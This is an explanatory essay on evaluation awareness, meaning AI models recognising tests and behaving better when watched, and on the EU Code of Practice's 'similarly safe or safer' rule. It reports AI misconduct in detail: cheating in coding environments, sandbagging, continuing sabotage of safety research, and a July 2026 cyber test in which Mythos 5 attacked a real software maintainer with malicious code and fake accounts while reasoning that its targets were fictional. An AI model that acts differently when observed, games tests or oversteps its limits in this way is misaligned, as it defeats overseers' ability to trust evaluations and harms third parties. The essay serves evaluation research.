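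Premise 2 assumes similarity between shifts instead of between situations. Nobody can check it directly, because that would require grading the answers that can't be graded. It would fail, for instance, if a model behaved well only where it expected someone to check.

Engineers rely on the same kind of argument when they test rocket parts in a vacuum chamber, but they know from physics which conditions the chamber has to reproduce. Without such a theory, benchmark designers can at best include many different shifts, such as changes of topic, difficulty and persona, and check whether a method works under all of them. If the benchmark is narrow, a method can score well by using shortcuts. TrojAI, for example, tests whether researchers can find harmful behaviours planted in a model. Some did well by searching for simple triggers, because most of the planted triggers were simple. That approach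 is little help against a model whose deception has no simple trigger.

Later studies have given developers more measurable shifts to choose from. The grid of topics and tasks shows which kind of change matters more for one sort of misalignment, and the experiments with fish and Python strings show that a shift that looks trivial can matter. None of these studies has tested premise 2. If anything, they make it less plausible, because people's first guesses about which shifts were alike were wrong even where the answers were easy to grade.

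In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models in real use, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. After the incidents, it added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve by any permitted means. These tests are a sensible stand-in for the failures Anthropic now knows about.

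## Models that can tell a test from real use

A stand-in test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. A hospital robot cannot tell whether its maker has released it, but a language model may recognise a test just by noticing that a company's name looks invented.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Let $x$ be everything the model receives, and let $D(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies $x$ as coming from a test and 0 otherwise. As Gunter and colleagues' remark about shutdown implies, a policy can behave one way when $D(x)=1$ and any other way when $D(x)=0$. If $D$ is right about every input, any behaviour in tests is compatible with any behaviour in use. This doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a policy.

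Changing the metric doesn't help. Suppose a model keeps the books for a real company and, in a test, for an invented company with the same accounts. A metric that compares only the accounts puts the two jobs at distance zero, like the dry and mopped corridors. The tester could add $D(x)$ as a coordinate, which would put every recognised test at least 1 away from every real job. But if safety is the probability of behaving well and the Lipschitz constant is 1, a perfect test score implies only that the probability in real use is at least $1-1=0$. The tester probably couldn't write $D$ down anyway, because nobody chooses which cues a language model learns to use, whereas an engineer does choose the length scale for a drone.

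Actual models make mistakes about whether they are in a test, so the problem is a matter of degree. Let $h$ be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and $g$ the share of real situations that it takes for tests. Let $a$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and $b$ its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

$$\text{rate in use}-\text{rate in tests}=(h-g)(b-a).$$

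With $h=0.9$, $g=0.1$, $a=0$ and $b=5\%$, the model misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and 4.5% of real situations. The two rates are equal if the model can't tell tests from real use ($h=g$) or if its belief doesn't affect its behavior ($a=b$). cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second condition *evaluation invariance*. It is a similarity assumption, and a tester who relies on it can leave $D$ out of the metric.

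A model may also behave worse in tests than in real use if it treats everything around it as unreal, in which case the tests overstate the danger.

### How well models recognise tests

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. For a plain yes-or-no judgement, AUROC equals $(1+h-g)/2$, so a score of 0.95 would mean that $h-g$ is 0.9.

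Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

These scores depend on how the researcher measures. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on which model's conversations serve as the examples of real use, since every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Replacing up to the last nine messages with another model's didn't remove this effect, which may be a problem for OpenAI's deployment simulation.

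Li and colleagues measured models' ability to tell a test from real use. A model that can do this when asked may never do it unprompted during a task.

A test's wording can also change a model's answers without any sign that the model has recognised a test. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-style and workplace-style wording. The exam style lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than 1,000, and made it worse at giving only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. On code repairs, the exam style improved the format of the answers but not their substance. Ahmed and colleagues call this evaluation awareness, but the model may just have learned that exam questions call for long answers.

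The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports the highest recent figure. In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic reports 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5, but its measure is narrower. As cheema explains, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activations, and a judge model counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice.

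A figure like 96% can make a large test much less informative. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 runs but states a suspicion that it is being tested in 96% of them. That leaves 12 runs without a stated suspicion, which put an upper limit of about 22% on $b$. Even this limit assumes that the model had no unstated suspicion in those 12 runs and that they are otherwise typical. If the tester could show that suspicion makes no difference to the model's behavior, all 300 runs would count and the limit would be 1%.

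### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in a programming environment built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

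Because only the line changed, the drop of 27 percentage points is better evidence than a comparison between runs in which the model did and didn't happen to mention a test. The drop may underestimate $b-a$, since Fable 5.2 could already have suspected a test in some runs without the line. But this result comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other environments, yet it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. A tester who used only obvious temptations would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

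Observational results are harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of the others. The model may have been more careful when it suspected a test, or the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. In one episode the model reasoned that the right response to a test might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

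A model can recognise a test and still behave badly in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

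A model can also act on recognizing a test without mentioning it. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (harmless labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) in tests but not in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses this model to find cases where the hints appear but the model's reasoning never mentions a test. A monitor that searched the reasoning for the word "test" would miss those cases.

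### The July 2026 cyber test

In the most serious recorded case, a model mistook something real for part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, as an attacker would have, and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

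In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had made them up. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that when the incident became public in August, UK AISI did not yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. The answer affects what to fix, because if the model had made an honest mistake, clearer information about what was real should have stopped it.

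### Replays with corrected facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at UK AISI by replaying the worst run. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The replay went like this:

1. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim".
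2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was live.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

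They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. But about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more than half the time when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

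The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about who would suffer. It continued in the other 3, and a failure rate of 12% (anywhere from about 3% to 31%, given so few runs) is still alarming. The researchers note that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where they might have more effect.

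Correcting the facts made no difference, which is strong evidence against the simple form of the honest-mistake explanation. The belief in a simulation could still have played a part, because Mythos 5 may have discounted the clarifications. It would have been right to do so in the replay, where everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the analysis because it suspected a simulation too often, but they think the problem is too small to undermine their findings about Mythos 5.

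Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was fictional. Its most common bad argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. It sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable. Honest errors would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details.

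Questioning a model is also unreliable because its answers can differ from its actions. If asked, Mythos 5 would often have correctly told a tester that the attack was harmful when it was about to carry it out. Six of the seven models compared showed some gap of this kind, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would come to harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

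### Why newer models attacked less

All of those replays started from one run. To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested the models in 100 varied scenarios, each with a simulated hacking exercise and a summary of earlier failed attempts to solve it. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
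|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

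The last column affects how some of the percentages should be interpreted. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so its 0% is weak evidence of what it would do if an attack were easy. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs were unfinished when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

The newer Claude models clearly attacked less than Mythos 5, and they mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and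 colleagues say their data can't settle the question.

In the notation used above, the rate in tests is $ha+(1-h)b$. It falls if $b$ falls, which would make the model safer in use, but it also falls if $h$ rises and the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose that $a$ is zero and $b$ has stayed at 60%. The model would then have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%. Recognising 96% of them, as reported for Mythos 5.2, would leave a rate of 2.4%. Recognition would have to be almost perfect to explain the whole drop, so better training probably explains part of it. This argument is rough because nobody knows how often the newer models recognised a test without mentioning it.

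GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if it had thought the consequences were real. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

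The July incident supports that advice, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real person. Models also make this mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained reasoning about being in a simulation. If a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, this mistake is itself a danger in real use. In other incidents, Anthropic contributed to the confusion, because the instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

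### More realistic tests

Testers can try to lower $h$ by making tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI used these methods to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In a later round, it gave models tasks in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI found no cases of models starting sabotage unprompted, but cautioned that evaluation awareness was increasing.

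A realistic test has to stay realistic while an agent explores it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which staff put an open-source agent in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of the people operating it. An agent that can identify a government testing body has a strong clue that it is being tested. Newer models have also tended to score higher at telling tests from real use, so transcripts that fool a model today may not fool its successor.

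Realism can also be dangerous. Live internet access made UK AISI's exercise more like a real attack, but it also let the agents reach real people. UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access among the changes it made before resuming. These precautions are sensible, but a model that can't reach most of the internet has another sign that it is being tested.

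### Raising and lowering awareness

Researchers can instead measure $b-a$ directly by changing what the model believes while keeping the task fixed. Adding a line to the prompt, as peralice did, takes the least effort. Such a line can raise the model's awareness of being tested, but the clarifications in the July replays suggest that a line claiming the situation is real may not lower it.

To lower a model's awareness that it is being tested, researchers use *steering*, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activations or removes one. They find the pattern by comparing activations from tests and real use to see what distinguishes them. Steering produces test runs in which the model doesn't treat the situation as a test, which in effect creates the overlap with real use that ordinary tests lack.

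The model trained to write type hints is a good check on steering because its trainers knew how it behaved in real use. Hua and colleagues (2025) showed that steering could make it behave in a test as it did with real users. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that, in ordinary models, removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Testers fear this effect because it makes a model look too safe in an ordinary test. But Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models, so a developer can't measure it in one model and use it to correct the results of another.

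Researchers don't know in advance whether an ordinary model behaves differently in tests, so the effects of steering are hard to interpret. If steering changes nothing, the model may behave the same way in tests and real use, or the researchers may have found only some of the cues it uses to recognise tests. If behaviour gets worse, the steering may have disturbed something else, such as the model's ability to detect harm. Steering in random directions at the same strength would help rule that out, but it wouldn't prove that the steered model behaves as the unsteered one will in real use.

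The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need this access to deal with test awareness that a model doesn't state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Developers have this access, but cheema points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, with little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

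## The EU rule for models "similarly safe or safer" than a tested one

A developer who tests one model well has to test the next one too, often within months. Because full testing is slow and expensive, EU rules let the developer rely partly on the assessment of another model. To do so, the developer has to compare models instead of situations, using a similarity metric written into a regulatory text.

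That text is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This chapter covers only models with what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations has this risk. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

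### The conditions

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines a *safe reference model*, which has already been assessed, and a *similarly safe or safer model*, which benefits from being compared with it. Both definitions apply to one systemic risk at a time, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. Every developer must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

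A model may count as a safe reference model if:

1. It was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its set-up lets it do, such as use tools) and safety measures. The Code takes this for granted if the developer made the model, or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
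3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A second model may count as similarly safe or safer if:

1. The developer, after looking for risks, foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
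3. There are no known differences in the characteristics listed above that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

Copies of the text differ on the last two conditions. The web version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* leaves architecture and affordances out of the third condition and requires the benchmarks to cover both general capabilities and those relevant to the risk. The list above follows the PDF, which probably has the final wording, since a template that another organisation based on the Code a month later also includes architecture and deployment.

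The first condition for a reference model is lenient. A model released before July 2025 needs no assessment under the Code, so it can be presumed safe based only on its release date. For newer models, the AI Office must have received the report but need not have approved it.

### A one-sided comparison

A model can score far below the reference model and still meet the benchmark condition, but a materially higher score on any relevant benchmark rules it out. This one-sided condition suits a safety argument better than an ordinary distance, which would also count lower scores against the model. Tests of a higher-scoring model are evidence about a lower-scoring one, just as a braking test with a heavy load is evidence about a light load.

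Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose a symmetric alternative, but for deciding when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. They would score the original and modified models on several broad capabilities and add up the differences. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

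Suppose a reference model's capability levels are 4, 3 and 5. A model with levels 2, 3 and 5 and a model with levels 4, 4 and 4 are both at a distance of 2 from it. The first would pass the Code's benchmark condition because none of its levels is higher than the reference model's. The second would fail unless its higher level in the middle capability made no material difference to the risk.

The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, though its text could be clearer on this point. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified by comparison has normally skipped parts of it. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of one percentage point, each dismissed as negligible, would add up to ten points.

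### Which duties fall away

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model | Falls away for that risk |
| Give external evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safety measures | Falls away for that risk |
| Publish a summary of the report on the model | Falls away |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Falls away if all the developer's models have this status |
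| Update the report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Falls away if the model has this status for every identified risk |
| Send the AI Office a report on the model | Remains, and must justify the use of the rule |
| Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents | Remains |

Losing external evaluation probably matters most for safety, because it is the main check by people who don't work for the developer. The public also loses the summary that would help outsiders notice a doubtful comparison.

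A model can lose its status as a reference, for example after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the second model. The rule doesn't require the developer to withdraw the second model in the meantime. But a separate part of the Code requires action, including withdrawal if necessary, once a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

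### A smaller model, new tools and further training

Suppose a developer has put a model, Large, through the full assessment and then trains a smaller model, Small, to imitate it. Out of 100 hacking tasks, Large solves 40 and Small solves 25. Small also scores lower on general benchmarks, has the same safety measures and will have the same kinds of users. The developer can reasonably treat Small as similarly safe for cyberattacks and skip external evaluation for that risk. If the developer also plans to sell Small as a voice companion, which Large never was, that use may create new ways to manipulate people. Small would then need the full assessment for manipulation.

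Now suppose Small also solves 40 tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so Small could be considerably better at hacking than Large despite the tie. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 4,600 tasks, which is a lot for a light-weight benchmark, though fewer would be enough if both models attempt the same tasks and tend to solve the same ones. The Code requires a safety margin, which should stop a developer from relying on a tie over 100 tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide the safety margin must be.

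Next, the developer lets the original Small, which solved 25 tasks, browse the web and run code. Its score on a benchmark without tools would stay the same. But the tools are a known difference in affordances, so the third condition fails if they could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The first condition may also fail, since Small might now carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. The Future of Life Institute's copy doesn't list affordances, so its third condition would cover the tools only through the general clause about other reasonable grounds.

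The Code also requires developers to evaluate a model with the tools it is expected to have when it is used. If Small solves 55 tasks with its tools and Large solved 40 without any, Small no longer qualifies. It might still qualify if the developer had assessed Large with the same tools and Large had solved 70.

Finally, suppose the developer gives Small no tools but trains it further on a bank's customer service records, and it still solves 25 hacking tasks. As the insecure-code experiments showed, narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The third condition covers changes in propensity, but only known ones. A hacking benchmark doesn't measure propensity, so a developer who ran no other tests might know of no difference to report. The clause about other reasonable grounds gives some protection, because a developer who has read those experiments would struggle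 to argue that such effects were unforeseeable.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can have the same benchmark score and still answer every question differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure that detects this, called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In its simplest form, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models pick the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if each model kept its accuracy but they answered independently.

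Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and both wrong on another 25%, picking the same wrong option on a third of those. The agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is therefore about 0.33. $\kappa$ is 1 if the models always pick the same option, and $-0.5$ if each is right exactly where the other is wrong, because they then never agree. The Code's benchmark condition treats these two cases alike, because both models score 50% in each.

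Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to use broad capability scores to decide what counts as a new model, because general-purpose models do so many things. They acknowledge that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its propensities, and therefore its risks, change. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to future work.

This gap matters more for some of the Code's risks than for others. A model that can't solve hacking tasks is of little use to a criminal, so a low score is good evidence that the risk of misuse is low. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, which also depends on what the model tends to do. Smaller models don't always behave better. In the worst runs of the UK AI Security Institute's reward hacking experiments, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague far more often than the larger one, although the larger model behaved worse in another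 scenario.

The condition also gives developers, who normally want high benchmark scores, a reason to want low ones, because a low score makes it easier to qualify for this rule. A developer could get a low score by testing carelessly, or a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both risks. Those methods would have to work even though models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

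### When a developer must assess a model again

A comparison holds only for the versions compared, so developers also need triggers for repeating it. The Code has two levels. During a model's life, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or new affordances. A full assessment is due before release, and again if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

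- further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests

If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

The glossary defines external validity as the quality that makes test results usable as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer can support it by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. There is no numerical standard. Evidence that a model had recognised its tests and behaved better as a result would presumably count against external validity.

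The Code defines a "similar model" as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the information available to the developer. If Small is similar to Large in this sense, an incident involving Large can force the developer to reassess Small, even if Small has had no incidents. This is a sensible counterpart to letting the developer rely on Large's good safety record when assessing Small.

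For the lighter tests, a developer can use a numerical trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests testing at each doubling of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Effective compute is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of how much models differ. Giving a model a browser uses no training compute, and the fine-tuning that made models praise Nazis used very little. The template therefore also lists events that trigger testing, including the end of each further training phase, access for new teams, new tools and signs of new capabilities on benchmarks.

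A better numerical trigger would be based on a limit on how much a model's behaviour could change for a given amount of further training, which would be a Lipschitz constant for models. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method for calculating this constant and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

Developers set and can revise the triggers in their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five companies' frameworks, in versions dated between April and September 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's and xAI's equivalents.

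Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, complained that none of the companies systematically announced in advance what test result would make it stop. Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, also cited a late revision by Anthropic, which removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk, but Campos suspected that the standard had also proved harder to meet than expected. Under the Code, a developer that revises its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

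### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is that effort should be proportionate to risk. Campos gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, its large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safety measures to the other two, most of the work should go into Opus. Testing all three equally would take much more work and probably reveal little about the smaller models that the tests of Opus hadn't covered.

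The number of models strengthens this argument. The Code's drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, so it makes sense to reserve them for the models most likely to be dangerous.

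This case is strong for a family of models that a developer trains together and releases with the same safety measures. It is weaker for a model that has had substantial further training of its own, because the benchmarks can miss changes this training may cause.

### Who applies the metric

Nine independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the conditions and decided which duties no longer apply when they are met. They took comments on several drafts from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate for showing compliance with the Act.

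The rule leaves the most important judgements to the developer. The developer chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and decides which margin of error is "negligible", which increase in risk is "material" and which differences it could have foreseen. It therefore makes the initial decision on whether the second model qualifies, even though it saves money if the model does.

Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms companies partly define for themselves, and that companies don't have to disclose their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

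This criticism applies only partly to the "similarly safe" rule. A developer that uses it must explain to the AI Office how both models meet every condition and why no external evaluator took part. It must also keep records of its key decisions and be able to justify its methods if the Office asks. The Office can therefore see much of the reasoning, but the public generally can't. Publishing the benchmarks and margins behind each comparison would be an easy improvement.

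The AI Office doesn't have to approve a comparison before the model is released, so its influence comes mostly from what it can do afterwards. The developer normally submits its report by the release date, but the Office may allow up to 15 more business days for the full version if the developer sends an interim one first.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has had the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

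The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

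There seems to be no public record of a company relying on the "similarly safe" rule, or of the Office rejecting a comparison. But a company could have used the rule without the public knowing, because it sends its justification to the Office in a report and, under the rule, no longer has to publish a summary.
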